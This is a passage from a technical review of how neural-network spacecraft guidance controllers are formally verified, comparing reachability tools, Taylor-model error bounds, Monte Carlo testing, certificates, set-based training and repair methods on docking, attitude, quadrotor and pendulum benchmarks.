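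The limit's shape can still be a problem for tools that only accept regions with straight edges, because they have to replace the disc of permitted velocities with a polygon inside it, as in the rendezvous benchmark. At the nearest corner, the disc has a radius of 0.4033 m/s. The edges of an octagon inside it come within 0.373 m/s of the centre, so in some orientations the octagon would exclude some of the permitted starting velocities. A regular polygon needs 17 sides to include them all in every orientation. With the starting velocities halved, a square would be enough.

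*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) replaces the nonlinear speed limit with a piecewise-linear one that the network verifier Marabou can handle. It also replaces a circular docking region with a radius of 0.5 metres with a square with sides of 0.7 metres. Such simplifications do no harm when the margin is large, so the nonlinear limit is a problem mainly because the margin is so thin.

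Halving the velocities both widened the margin and shrank the starting region, so JuliaReach's proof doesn't separate the two effects. Splitting the full range of velocities into four squares, each 0.28 m/s wide like the one JuliaReach handled, would test them separately. If JuliaReach could verify all four, the problem would be solved and the size of the starting region would have been the obstacle. If it failed on all four, the thin margin at their outer corners would be the more likely cause, though the network may also be harder to enclose at higher speeds. JuliaReach's developers split the starting region for several other problems, into 240 boxes in one case, but they report no such attempt for docking.

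### Later attempts

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tried the full region again in September with a new tool, CLIPPER. CLIPPER treats the network and the motion over many time steps as one large function, and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. They replaced the continuous motion with discrete steps and ran CLIPPER, CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax on that version of the problem. None of the four tools returned a verdict on docking.

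Other papers use the docking equations with different controllers, so their results don't cover the competition's network. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) adds a neural network correction to a linear quadratic regulator. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains its own network and looks for a certificate, a function of the state whose values show that flights stay safe and reach the goal.

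The strongest docking result so far also uses different controllers. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) proved in November that three controllers keep the chaser safe until it has docked. The proof covers a starting region that contains the competition's. The enclosures took more than 850 time steps to settle around the target, over 20 times the benchmark's horizon. Verifying each controller took 15 to 65 minutes, including repairs to commands that blocked the proof.

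These controllers divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed command in each. The verifier looks up the command instead of bounding the output of 512 neurons, and the lookup adds no error. The result suggests that neither the orbital motion nor a long horizon rules out a proof, and that the main obstacle for the competition's network is bounding its commands tightly enough.

The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of variables. In one controller, 3,309 repaired cells made up less than 0.001% of the total, which implies more than 330 million cells, or about 135 divisions along each of the four variables. The same resolution in six variables would give about 6 trillion cells, although a verifier only has to check those that flights can reach.

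The competition's network remains unverified. Kresse and colleagues also simulated it, and every flight from their starting region was safe. From a wider set of starts, on a circle of 130 metres, 95.2% of 1,000 flights were safe. A counterexample in a thinly sampled part of the competition's region remains possible.

### Six states and twelve

The attitude control and quadrotor problems are useful to compare because their networks both have three hidden layers of 64 neurons and issue a command every 0.1 seconds. In the attitude control problem, the network turns a rigid body whose state is three rotation rates and three numbers for its orientation. The body must stay out of a small box of states for 3 seconds. In the quadrotor problem, the quadrotor must climb about a metre and be within 6 centimetres of its target altitude after 5 seconds.

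| Problem | State variables | Uncertain at the start | Commands | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | 4 | 4 | 40 | unknown, 95 s | no result | unknown, 7 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 6 | 30 | verified, 5 s | verified, 3 s | verified, 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 6 | 50 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown, 10 s |

The differences in this table may reflect the width of the starting regions as well as the increase from six state variables to twelve. Both regions have six uncertain variables, because six of the quadrotor's variables start at exactly zero. But each attitude variable has a range of only 0.01, while the quadrotor's positions and velocities each have a range of 0.8.

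JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor after its developers cut each range from 0.8 to 0.008, which is close to the width in the attitude problem. That took about 10 seconds, compared with 7 for attitude control. For narrow regions, doubling the number of state variables made little difference to the tool's run time, though the comparison is rough because the units differ. Covering the original region with pieces that small would require 100⁶, or a trillion, runs. At 10 seconds each, that would take more than 300,000 years on one machine.

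The attitude requirement is also easier to prove. A flight avoids a six-dimensional box if, at every moment, at least one variable is outside the box's range, so the enclosure can be loose in the other five. The quadrotor's altitude must end inside a narrow band, so a loose bound on altitude leaves the verdict at *unknown*.

Akinwande and colleagues do see an effect of dimension. In their discrete-time tests, CORA reached no verdict on attitude control or the 12-state aeroplane, which they attribute to an approach that needs more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow. But CORA verified attitude control in 5 seconds in the competition, with the same six variables and the same network, so the discrete-time version must have added some other difficulty. Akinwande and colleagues caution that performance in continuous time doesn't necessarily carry over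 to discrete time, because the discretised system behaves differently.

Training can matter more than dimension or time horizon. The competition's navigation problem has two controllers of the same size for the same four-variable robot. CORA took 412 seconds to verify one and 2.3 seconds to verify the other, which had been trained on sets of states.

### Growth from splitting

CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor by dividing the starting region into 1,024 pieces, with eight divisions along each position coordinate and two along one velocity. Eight divisions along all six uncertain variables would have made 262,144 pieces, and at the same speed the run would have taken ten days instead of 58 minutes.

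In general, halving the range of every uncertain variable multiplies the number of pieces by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of uncertain variables. By the Taylor error bound from the section on event maps, it also divides the error of an order-k polynomial by 2ᵏ⁺¹. To divide the error by a factor E, an order-k method therefore needs about

E^(n/(k+1))

pieces. The table shows the result for six variables and an error 1,000 times smaller.

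| Order | Pieces | Coefficients per polynomial | Coefficients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000,000 | 7 | 7,000,000,000 |
| 4 | about 4,000 | 210 | about 840,000 |
| 8 | 100 | 3,003 | about 300,000 |

These figures assume equal pieces and a smooth function. Automatic domain splitting can use fewer pieces. The figures help explain why high-order polynomials are attractive for wide starting regions, and why tools that use first-order expansions in the starting state need narrow ones.

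CLIPPER can also split a set partway through a trajectory, instead of only at the start. With 96 pieces in each case, Akinwande and colleagues found that this made the final set's volume 1.4 times smaller for a wheeled vehicle and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control. If the reduction is spread evenly over the state variables, each variable's range is only 8% narrower for the vehicle, which has four variables, and 9% narrower for attitude control, which has six.

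### Growth from frequent commands

The competition's pole-balancing problem has only four state variables, but its controller issues 500 commands, one every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. CORA needed 227 seconds even for the reduced starting region, and CROWN-Reach returned *unknown*. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent commands may make the enclosures more conservative.

More frequent commands increase the total error from operations that lose precision once per command, however short the command is. These include converting one type of set to another, merging small generators and drawing a box around a tilted set. Errors that grow in proportion to a command's duration don't add up in this way. If a bound on the force is off by 0.1 newtons, holding each command for half as long halves the resulting error in velocity, so twice as many commands produce the same total.

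Suppose these losses widen the set by 1% at each command. After the docking problem's 40 commands, the set is 1.5 times as wide as it should be. After 500 commands, it is 145 times as wide. After the asteroid-belt transfer's 40,000 commands, the factor is a 173-digit number. The widening at each command would have to stay below 0.0017% to keep that set from doubling in width.

A controller that pulls nearby flights together can offset these losses. If it narrows the true set by 2% per command, the enclosure still shrinks despite a 1% loss. An analysis can therefore run for hundreds of steps, as the one by Kresse and colleagues did, without the sets growing out of control. Event maps avoid the losses because they have no error interval, although long flights can need many more subdomains.

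### Growth from polynomial size

High-order polynomials reduce splitting, but each one takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. If all seven inputs of Evans and Armellin's Mars network were uncertain at the start, each component of the final state would be a polynomial with 330 coefficients at order 4 and 6,435 at order 8.

The computing time grows faster than the number of coefficients. To multiply two order-k polynomials in n variables and drop the terms above order k, a program has to compute

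(2n + k)!/((2n)! k!)

products of coefficients. With seven variables, that is 3,060 products at order 4 and 319,770 at order 8.

An ordinary evaluation of the Mars network takes about 17,000 multiplications, one for each weight. With order-4 polynomials in seven variables, each weight multiplies 330 coefficients, and each of the 320 sine neurons needs three polynomial multiplications. By a rough count, one evaluation then takes about 8.6 million multiplications, about 500 times as many as an ordinary evaluation. At order 8 it takes about 826 million, or about 48,500 times as many. The program has to repeat this evaluation at every stage of every integration step of the flight.

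Evans and Armellin avoided most of this computation by varying only the three position coordinates. An order-4 polynomial then has 35 coefficients, and evaluating the network takes about as much work as 47 ordinary evaluations.

### The same computing spent on random flights

Monte Carlo testing avoids these problems because the number of flights needed for a given bound on the failure rate doesn't depend on the number of variables.

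The Mars analysis ended with 478 subdomains. Each split replaced one subdomain with two, so the program must have computed 955 maps, including those for subdomains it later split. At the 47 ordinary flights per map counted above, the whole analysis took roughly as much work as 45,000 simulated flights. If all 45,000 succeeded, an engineer could state with 95% confidence that at most one flight in 15,000 fails. The subdomains' bounds, by contrast, are meant to cover every start.

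If the velocities and the mass were uncertain too, and halving each of these four ranges once were enough, there would be 16 times as many subdomains, and each map would take about ten times as much computation. The analysis would take as much computation as 7.7 million simulated flights, while establishing the one-in-15,000 bound would still take only 45,000 flights.

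## Checking whether a computed bound is a proof

Event maps do not include an error interval, so a reviewer of a map of "safe" subdomains has to check whether each bound holds for the equations, and then whether the equations describe the spacecraft closely enough.

### When the remainder is an estimate

Evans and Armellin say that polynomial bounding lets them constrain the outcomes of a flight "rigorously". Their bound on the polynomial is rigorous, because the term-by-term rule never gives too small a range, but they extrapolate the remainder from the fitted curve, so their bound on the remainder is not.

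In the braking example, the estimated error at order 4 was 0.00006 m/s, a third of the true error. Widening the polynomial's range by that much gives a lower bound of 0.34653 m/s for the gate speed, but the slowest craft arrives at 0.34641 m/s.

Part of the shortfall arises because a least-squares curve runs through the middle of the data, so some terms lie above it. At order 4 the curve gives 0.00036 m/s, but the program has already computed that term as 0.00045 m/s. Even a perfect prediction of the order-5 term, 0.000125 m/s, would underestimate the error, because the error is the sum of all the missing terms, and those from order 6 onward add another 0.000055 m/s.

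Evans and Armellin argue that the extrapolated value is an upper bound because they add up absolute values at each order. Those sums bound the terms the program has computed, but not later ones. If we added 0.1s⁵ to the gate speed, the order-4 polynomial and the estimate would stay the same, while the error would grow to about 0.1 m/s. To get a true bound from Taylor's theorem, we would need the fifth derivative across the whole region, but the coefficients only contain derivatives at the centre.

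This may not matter much in practice. After one split, the lower bound in the farther half of the region is still wrong, but only by 0.000008 m/s. The requirement concerns the highest speed, where the margin is now thousands of times the error.

The estimate becomes a problem when a limit lies close to the bound. Suppose a latch at the gate needed at least 0.3465 m/s to close. The map with one polynomial would accept every start, although craft from the last 8 millimetres of the region would arrive too slowly. A reviewer should ask for the accepted subdomain closest to the limit and compare its margin with the estimated remainder. A margin of a thousand times the estimate is strong evidence, but twice the estimate is not enough, because the actual error in the braking example is larger than that.

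In a comet landing studied by Izzo and colleagues, the spacecraft must be moving at no more than 0.5 m/s at an altitude of 250 metres in at least 99% of cases. Their event map puts the speed below 0.23 m/s in 99.76% of cases, well within the requirement. They describe this as certifying the requirement, and Monte Carlo simulations of the full motion confirmed that the polynomial was accurate enough. In their discussion, however, they call a fully rigorous proof an open challenge in the general case, and suggest Taylor models as a promising approach that would take more computation.

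### When the remainder is enclosed

A way to enclose the remainder of an event map has existed for two decades. Grote, Makino and Berz (2005), in *High-order Validated Representation of Poincaré Maps*, start from a Taylor model of the motion and find the crossing time by the same kind of polynomial inversion that Evans and Armellin use. They then check the result. For the braking example, with time measured from the reference craft's arrival at the gate, the check goes like this:

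1. Find a time when no craft has reached the gate yet, and a later time when all of them have. Here, 25 seconds before and 30 seconds after will do.
2. Check that every craft moves toward the gate throughout that window. The speeds lie between 0.327 and 0.547 m/s, so each craft crosses exactly once.
3. Guess an error for the crossing-time polynomial, say 0.1 seconds either way.
4. Check that every craft is still short of the gate at the early end of its predicted interval and past it at the late end. The craft that starts 110 metres away is 5 centimetres short at the early end and 2 centimetres past at the late end. The others pass too.

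This proves the crossing time to within 0.1 seconds and, because the craft slow by 0.004 m/s every second, the gate speed to within 0.0004 m/s. The lower bound becomes 0.3462 m/s, which is correct. With a guess of 0.04 seconds, the farthest craft would still be about 2 millimetres short of the gate at the late end, so the program would have to try a larger guess. A real program bounds the distance for all starting states at once.

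The flight before the event is usually the hard part. Here the equations have an exact solution, but for a flight steered by a network, the program must carry an error interval through every integration step. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, warn that guaranteed bounds can become overly pessimistic or that the integration can break down. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) describes Taylor models more favorably, as able to carry wide starting regions over long integration times.

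Rigorous integration can be hard. Wittig and colleagues report that a rigorous Taylor-model integrator that also splits the starting region could follow the asteroid Apophis only until shortly after its 2029 encounter with Earth. To get further, they developed a method that splits the region based on an estimated error. Grote and colleagues note that many applications don't need the rigorous step and run faster without it. Skipping it is reasonable, but the result should then be labeled "estimated", not "proved".

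### Errors in the terms that the program keeps

The remainder covers only the terms that the program leaves out, but the coefficients it keeps can also be slightly wrong. Evans and Armellin compute these coefficients with a Runge–Kutta integrator, which adjusts its steps to keep an estimated error small. Their final bound does not account for that error.

Rounding adds a little more error. *Improving the Round Taylor Method and an automatic procedure to solve ODEs* (2026) explains that each step's rounding error carries into later steps, where it may grow, so a bound on the Taylor remainder alone doesn't bound the error in the stored numbers.

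For most spacecraft, rounding error should be a reviewer's smallest concern. Double-precision arithmetic is accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶ per operation. Wittig and colleagues report that errors in Apophis's position along one direction grow by a factor of 40,000 between 2029 and 2036. A single rounding error that grew by the same factor would still be only a few parts in 10¹².

A strict proof has to account for rounding error, which is simple to do by rounding the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) describes software that uses a single error term to cover rounding, truncation and any small polynomial terms it drops to save computation. Bünger (2024) improves a MATLAB Taylor model toolbox whose bounds also account for all numerical and rounding errors.

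Before reporting a failing flight as a counterexample, JuliaReach and CORA enclose it with guaranteed bounds. Sasaki and colleagues say that CROWN-Reach instead falsifies some problems by random simulation. The difference matters only when the flight barely breaks the limit.

### Missed events

Before a program can expand the motion around an event, it has to find the event on the reference flight. Most simulation software evaluates the event condition at each integration step and checks whether its sign has changed. If the sign changes twice between two steps, the software detects neither change. Suppose a spacecraft crosses the edge of Mars's sphere of influence in a straight line at 296 m/s and goes no deeper than 1% of the radius. It stays inside for about six days, so an integrator taking longer steps could miss the visit.

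In *Reliable event detection for Taylor methods in astrodynamics*, Biscani and Izzo (2022) simulated a spacecraft orbiting the asteroid Eros, where sunlight pushes on the spacecraft except when it is in shadow. A standard integrator at its tightest setting kept the position error to about a micrometre when the simulation left out eclipses. When eclipses were included, the integrator stepped over some of them, and the error reached about 260 metres.

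Their own method represents the event condition within each step as a polynomial in time and searches for all its roots. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has no positive roots if its coefficients never change sign, and exactly one positive root if they change sign once. If there are more changes, the program halves the time interval and tries again. This kept the error on the Eros orbit below a nanometre, but the run took 36 seconds instead of 7.

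Grazing events, where a flight touches a boundary without crossing it, are still a problem. The polynomial then has a double root, and Biscani and Izzo warn that this can slow the search or make it miss the event.

When computing closest approach, Evans and Armellin's program may refine the wrong pass if a flight makes two close passes and the closer one falls between integration steps. The reported miss distance is then larger than the real one, which is harmless for a rendezvous but could hide a dangerous pass when the requirement is collision avoidance.

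Even when the program finds the right event on the reference flight, other flights in the subdomain may never reach it. Suppose the braking example allowed position errors of up to 30 metres. The reference craft would still cross the gate, and the inversion would still work. But for a craft that starts 130 metres away, the order-4 polynomial predicts a gentle arrival at the gate, at 0.014 m/s, when the craft actually stops 5 metres short. Grote and colleagues' first check would catch this, because there is no time by which every craft has crossed.

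### Sensors, thrusters and missing forces

A bound that passes all these checks is a proof about the equation ẋ = f(x, N(x)), in which the network receives the exact state x. The real network receives the navigation system's estimate, x + e, where e is the navigation error, so the command is N(x + e).

Huang and colleagues note that the starting region can represent uncertainty about where the vehicle is. That covers the error at the start, but the navigation system makes a new error at every command. The toy vehicle from the first section was within about 5 millimetres of zero after 50 steps. If its position sensor can be off by up to 5 centimetres, the vehicle can end up about 5.5 centimetres from zero.

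A Taylor polynomial can include a constant sensor bias as one extra variable. If the error can change at every command, 50 commands add 50 variables. With one more variable for the starting position, an order-4 polynomial would have 341,055 coefficients. Step-by-step tools handle a changing error more easily because they can add an interval for it each time they bound the network, though this loosens the enclosure.

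JuliaReach's developers treated the acceleration error of the competition's wheeled vehicle as constant, so their proof covers any constant error in the permitted range but not one that changes during the drive.

The difference can be large in orbit. Suppose a chaser coasts in the docking problem's orbit while an unmodelled force accelerates it perpendicular to the orbital plane at one micrometre per second squared. If the force is constant, the chaser moves at most 1.9 metres out of the plane. If the force reverses every half orbit, in step with the chaser's own oscillation, the displacement reaches 19 metres after five orbits. Sunlight pressure can vary at this rate because a satellite may pass through the planet's shadow once per orbit.

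Thrust errors raise the same issue. Izzo and colleagues' event maps can treat physical parameters as variables, along with the starting state, so an engine that is always 1% too weak would add only one variable.

Simplifying gravity can also leave a gap in a proof. The Clohessy–Wiltshire equations leave out terms that grow with the square of the separation. At Evans and Armellin's planned starting position, in an orbit like the docking problem's, those terms come to about 0.12 micrometres per second squared. A constant acceleration of that size would move a spacecraft 12 metres in 4 hours, more than twice their position tolerance. The network would probably correct most of this, since it keeps reacting to the chaser's position, but a proof that omits the terms doesn't show that it will. An analyst could cover the omitted terms by adding a small unknown acceleration to the equations, with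 a range wide enough to include them, and bounding the flight for every value in that range.

### The network as coded

A verifier usually analyses a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the onboard computer rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. The order of the additions can also change the result.

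Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a correct bound on a network's output in exact arithmetic need not contain the output of the deployed network. They also built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such networks.

Those networks were deliberately sabotaged. An ordinary guidance network that runs on one processor, with its operations in a fixed order, should differ from the same network computed in exact arithmetic only by small rounding errors. An engineer can bound that difference and treat it as another disturbance to the command. Fixed-point arithmetic makes this easier because its rounding error has a known limit, and Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible route to sound verification of deployed networks. The bound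 needs checking again if the weights are later compressed or the network is moved to another processor.

### One pendulum, two verdicts

In the 2026 competition's single pendulum problem, a modelling choice reversed the verdict. A network applies a torque to an inverted pendulum that starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, at rest or falling outward at up to 0.2 radians per second. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start.

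CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach analysed the problem as stated, with a new command every 0.05 seconds, and all three verified the specification. immrax falsified it for the same network, but with continuously updated commands. A simulated pendulum that started at the largest angle and outward speed was still outside the permitted range after 0.5 seconds.

The verdicts concern different closed loops, so they don't contradict each other. The half-second example from the section on enclosures suggests why they differ. A held command was chosen when the vehicle was farther from its target, so it may push harder than a continuously updated one. That is probably why the pendulum gets back in time with held commands, though with little margin.

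Sasaki and colleagues name attitude control as a second problem where continuous feedback changed the outcome. However, a table in their report lists immrax's result as falsified, while the text describes the problem as verified. A reviewer would have to rerun the tool to find out which is right.

Replacing continuous motion with discrete steps can also introduce error. The competition's discrete-time versions use Euler's method, which assumes the rate of change stays constant during each step. With 60-second steps, this method would make a coasting chaser's out-of-plane oscillation grow by about 21% per orbit, although the real oscillation stays the same size.

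### What Monte Carlo testing shares, and a checklist

Monte Carlo testing has no remainder, because every run simulates a complete flight. But like reachability analysis, it can miss events if the simulator checks for them only at its own time steps, and it is affected by any errors in the equations of motion.

Many of the other gaps are easier to close in a simulator than in a proof, as the last column of the table below shows. Neither a better simulator nor a proof can include a force or fault that nobody has thought of.

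Simulations can also test a certificate with little computation. If a simulated flight ends clearly outside the bound for its subdomain, the bound is wrong, even if the flight is safe. The corners are worth simulating first. In the braking example, only one random start in about 1,900 would show that the lower bound is wrong, whereas the start at 110 metres shows it immediately.

A reviewer can start with the command timing and the list of disturbances, because both take only a few minutes to read and an error in either can invalidate everything else.

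| Check | What would settle it | Monte Carlo testing |
|---|---|---|
| Commands update as they do in flight | the same hold time and delays in the model | can cover it by running the flight code |
| Navigation error enters at every command | a bounded error added each time the network runs | can cover it with a sensor model |
| Thrust errors and other disturbances can vary during the flight | bounds that hold for any variation within the stated range | can cover the variations that engineers think to simulate |
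| The equations include all forces that matter | a bounded extra acceleration for whatever they omit | has the same gap |
| The coded network matches the analysed one | a bound on the difference, added to the command | can cover it by running the code on the flight processor |
| Every start reaches the intended event | proof that each flight crosses exactly once in the time window | has the same gap if it checks only at steps |
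| The remainder bound holds across the subdomain | an enclosure, or at least a margin far larger than the estimate | doesn't have this gap |
| The bound includes integration and rounding errors | guaranteed integration with outward rounding | has the same gap, though it is usually tiny |

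## What to do with regions that cannot be verified

After an *unknown* verdict, an engineer can look for a real failure, tighten the bounds, change the controller, prove the requirement another way, or add a safeguard that acts in flight. Looking for a failure usually takes the least computing, so it comes first. Changing the controller means repeating every test and proof.

### Search first, then split

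The search for a violation needs a few hundred simulated flights from random starting points in the undecided region, flights from its corners, and an optimiser that starts from the worst of them. If one flight clearly breaks the requirement, there is no point in tightening the bounds.

If every simulated flight passes, the worst one can be used to estimate how finely to split the region to bring the bound below the limit. Suppose the limit on some quantity is 1, the computed bound is 1.3 and the worst simulated flight reaches 0.9. If the gap of 0.4 comes from second-order terms, as most of it did in the braking example, halving the range of every uncertain variable divides the gap by about four. Two rounds of halving reduce the gap to about 0.025 and the bound to about 0.925. With two uncertain variables, this splits the region into 16 pieces.

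If the worst flight reaches 0.99, the bound needs three rounds of splitting, which produce 64 pieces with two variables but 262,144 with six. With six variables, a tighter representation is the better choice, such as a higher-order polynomial or a bound on the squared speed instead of the speed.

The mission can also avoid starting the network in the undecided region. In Evans and Armellin's rendezvous, every rejected subdomain has the chaser starting more than 41.25 metres too far out in x. The previous guidance phase could keep this error below 41.25 metres, instead of 55, so that the network starts only from accepted positions. This wouldn't work for their Mars transfer, where the rejected subdomains reach the planned start.

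### Training on sets of states

Some networks are much easier to verify than others, and training can aim to produce them. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) presents a way to do this for classifiers, and *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extends it to controllers.

Ordinary training gives the network one state at a time. Set-based training gives it a small box of states, which the program carries through the layers as a zonotope. The result is an enclosure of all the outputs for that box. If the enclosure has centre c and width d, and the correct output is y, the loss is

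½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln d,

where ε is the half-width of the input box and η sets how much the width matters. The first term pulls the centre toward the right answer, and the second pulls the outer points inward. Wendl and colleagues use this loss for the critic, a second network that predicts future reward. For the controller, they replace the first term with the usual push toward higher predicted reward.

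The penalty favours controllers whose commands change slowly with the state. For example, in a controller with a single weight, u = −wx, inputs within ε of some x give commands that span d = 2ε|w|, so a smaller |w| gives a smaller loss. In a larger network, d also includes the looseness of the enclosure, so training also favours weights for which the verifier can bound the commands tightly.

The competition's navigation task, where CORA needed 412 seconds for one network and 2.3 for the other, compares standard training with this method. Sasaki and colleagues add that CORA could verify the standard network only by recursively splitting the problem. Wendl and colleagues tried four tools on the same kind of task:

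| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 4 s |
| NNV | not verified | 1,903 s |

The group that invented the training method also develops CORA, so the results from the other tools are more convincing. Across their test problems, Wendl and colleagues could verify set-trained controllers for input errors up to nine times larger than they could for controllers trained with other methods. One of these methods, adversarial training, shows the network individual bad inputs found by an attack. It helped against that same attack, but the guaranteed worst-case performance was no better than with standard training.

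Training on sets took about twice as long as ordinary training when the penalty applied only to the controller's outputs, and about five times as long when it also applied to the critic's. One set-trained quadrotor also reached its goal more slowly. A spacecraft controller trained this way would probably take longer or use more propellant. The penalty discourages steep responses, such as a minimum-fuel throttle's jumps between zero and full, so this training looks better suited to rendezvous than to fuel-optimal landing.

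### Repairing a few commands

Retraining a controller can change its commands everywhere, including where it was already safe. The November 2026 docking proof by Kresse and colleagues used a more local method. Their controllers look up one fixed command per cell, so a program can change one command without changing the others.

When the reachability analysis finds a cell (a set of states) whose command leads into the unsafe region, the program tries other commands for that cell. Sometimes none works because the vehicle is already going too fast to brake in time. The program then goes back one time step and looks for commands that keep the vehicle safe for two steps, going back further if necessary. Finally, a constraint solver picks one command for each affected cell so that the repairs are compatible.

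In one example, a controller that steers a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 random runs, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three time steps. The program repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The random runs had almost never visited some of those cells, so the violations may have been rare failures, or they may have existed only in the analysis's loose enclosure of the reachable states. The random runs fit either explanation because they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

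A smooth guidance network has no cells, so this method doesn't apply to it directly. An engineer would have to replace the network with a cell-based controller or add a patch that the verifier can also handle.

### Certificates that check one step at a time

Some proofs avoid long chains of enclosures altogether. A Lyapunov-barrier certificate is a function V that gives every state a number, a bit like a height on a landscape that the vehicle can only descend. For fixed numbers α > β and ε > 0, it has to meet three conditions:

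- V is at most β at every starting state.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

If a flight starts where V is at or below β, V can only decrease along the flight, so it never reaches an unsafe state. If V also has a lowest value, it can't decrease forever, so the flight must reach the goal.

For the toy vehicle from the first section, whose position x shrinks by a tenth at each step, we can use V = |x|, with β = 1 for the starting range, α = 2 for the wall, and |x| ≤ 0.05 as the goal. Outside the goal, each step lowers V by 0.1|x|, which is at least 0.005. This proves that the vehicle never hits the wall and reaches the goal within (1 − 0.05)/0.005 = 190 steps. The advantage is that we only had to analyze one step of the motion, though the time bound is loose, since the vehicle actually takes at most 29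 steps.

For a neural network controller, nobody knows a suitable V in advance. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* therefore trains a second network to serve as V for the docking task. The procedure trains both networks together until they meet the conditions at every training point. The verifier Marabou then searches for states that break a condition. If it finds one, the procedure adds nearby states to the training data and starts again.

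Both networks are tiny, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons for the controller and 30 for the certificate. Even so, the basic method produced a verified certificate only once, for starts within 1 metre of the target along each axis. This rose to 3 metres when V was fixed by hand in the goal and unsafe regions and the network had to learn only the rest. Every attempt beyond 3 metres exceeded the 12-hour limit.

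Chaining certificates covered a larger region. An inner controller docks the chaser from a small region, and the next controller only has to bring the chaser into that region. Five such stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis, after 5.7 hours of training and checking. The competition's starting positions are at least six times as far away.

The proof guarantees that the chaser docks eventually, but it gives no useful deadline. V only has to fall by 10⁻⁷ per step, so at one step per second, a fall of 1 could take 116 days. Simulated flights with similar networks typically docked in about a minute. The proof also covers only the states at each step, not the motion between them.

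A newer study, *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026), obtains a usable docking deadline, though for much simpler controllers. Language models propose a matrix that turns the state into thrust, together with a quadratic function V. If each step multiplies V by at most a fixed ρ < 1, then after n steps V is at most ρⁿ times its starting value, which limits how long docking can take. With the two best language models, the typical guarantee was docking within 38 or 39 one-second steps from starts a little over a metre away, compared with 40 steps for an optimiser without a language model. The proof checker Lean verified the best designs.

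In one study, looking for certificates during the search for controllers worked better than looking afterwards. A search that kept certified designs as it went produced new ones in every run. When the search ignored certificates, it produced 9,399 controllers, and certificates were later found for only two. The controllers have no neural network and the basic model has no thrust limit, but the result probably applies to neural network controllers too, because a controller designed without a proof in mind may not have a proof of the chosen form.

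### Looking several steps ahead

The distance to the target is a natural choice for V, but it doesn't fall at every step, because a chaser that is drifting away has to brake before it can return. The k-induction method deals with this by checking k steps ahead instead of one.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* applies it to docking. The property is that within some number of steps, either the distance |x| + |y| or the speed |ẋ| + |ẏ| falls by at least a fixed amount. If a chaser never got any closer, its speed would have to keep falling by at least that amount until it dropped below zero, which is impossible. So every chaser must move toward the target at some point.

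Marabou proved the property for positions within 25 metres and velocities within 0.2 m/s along each axis. The proof required 71 subregions and a horizon of at most 12 steps. The subregions near the target were the hardest to verify.

The result doesn't prove that a chaser will dock, because it could move closer and then drift away. Ruling that out requires proving a second property, which the study leaves to future work. The argument also depends on the property holding everywhere the chaser goes, so it no longer applies once the chaser leaves the checked region.

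The original network, with 256 neurons per layer, failed this test. In one counterexample, the chaser flew steadily away from the target before turning round. The proof worked only after a redesign with 20 neurons per layer, ReLU activations and a reward based on |x| + |y|. Forward and backward reachability both failed on the same task. A grid of cells also failed because, even with smaller cells, the analysis kept finding loops in which the chaser might circle forever.

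### Learned reach-avoid tubes

Before spending more effort on an undecided region, it helps to know whether any controller could succeed from there. A backward reach-avoid tube is the set of states from which some sequence of commands reaches the goal within time T without a collision. If a starting state lies outside the tube, retraining cannot make the network succeed within T.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the tube from a value function, which is zero or negative inside the tube and positive outside. The value function is the solution to a differential equation, usually computed on a grid. Full docking has 13 state variables, including orientation and rotation rates, so a grid with 51 points per variable would have about 10²² points.

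Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues replaced the grid with a sine-activated network in *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (May 2026). They trained it to satisfy the differential equation and to match the outcomes of flights planned by a model predictive controller. Training for 13 variables took 28 hours. The network also serves as the controller, because its slope shows which way to fire each thruster.

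The exact value function would amount to a proof, but the learned one is an approximation. Thorup and colleagues compared the learned function with a grid solution on a simpler problem with six variables. The learned tube contained 81% of the states in the grid's tube and wrongly included 0.15% of the states outside it. Some of these errors may come from the grid, which blurs sharp corners such as the docking port, but a sound method would never label a bad state as good.

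Simulation provides stronger evidence. In 10,000 random flights with 13 variables, 98.88% docked, 0.58% collided and the rest ran out of time. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, the collision rate is at most about 0.72% with 95% confidence. This is an ordinary Monte Carlo guarantee for a model with no disturbances and a non-tumbling target.

### Filters that override commands

A runtime filter checks each command before the thrusters carry it out and replaces any unsafe command with a backup. Astrobee's switch to its standard controller during the first docking attempt was a simple safeguard of this kind.

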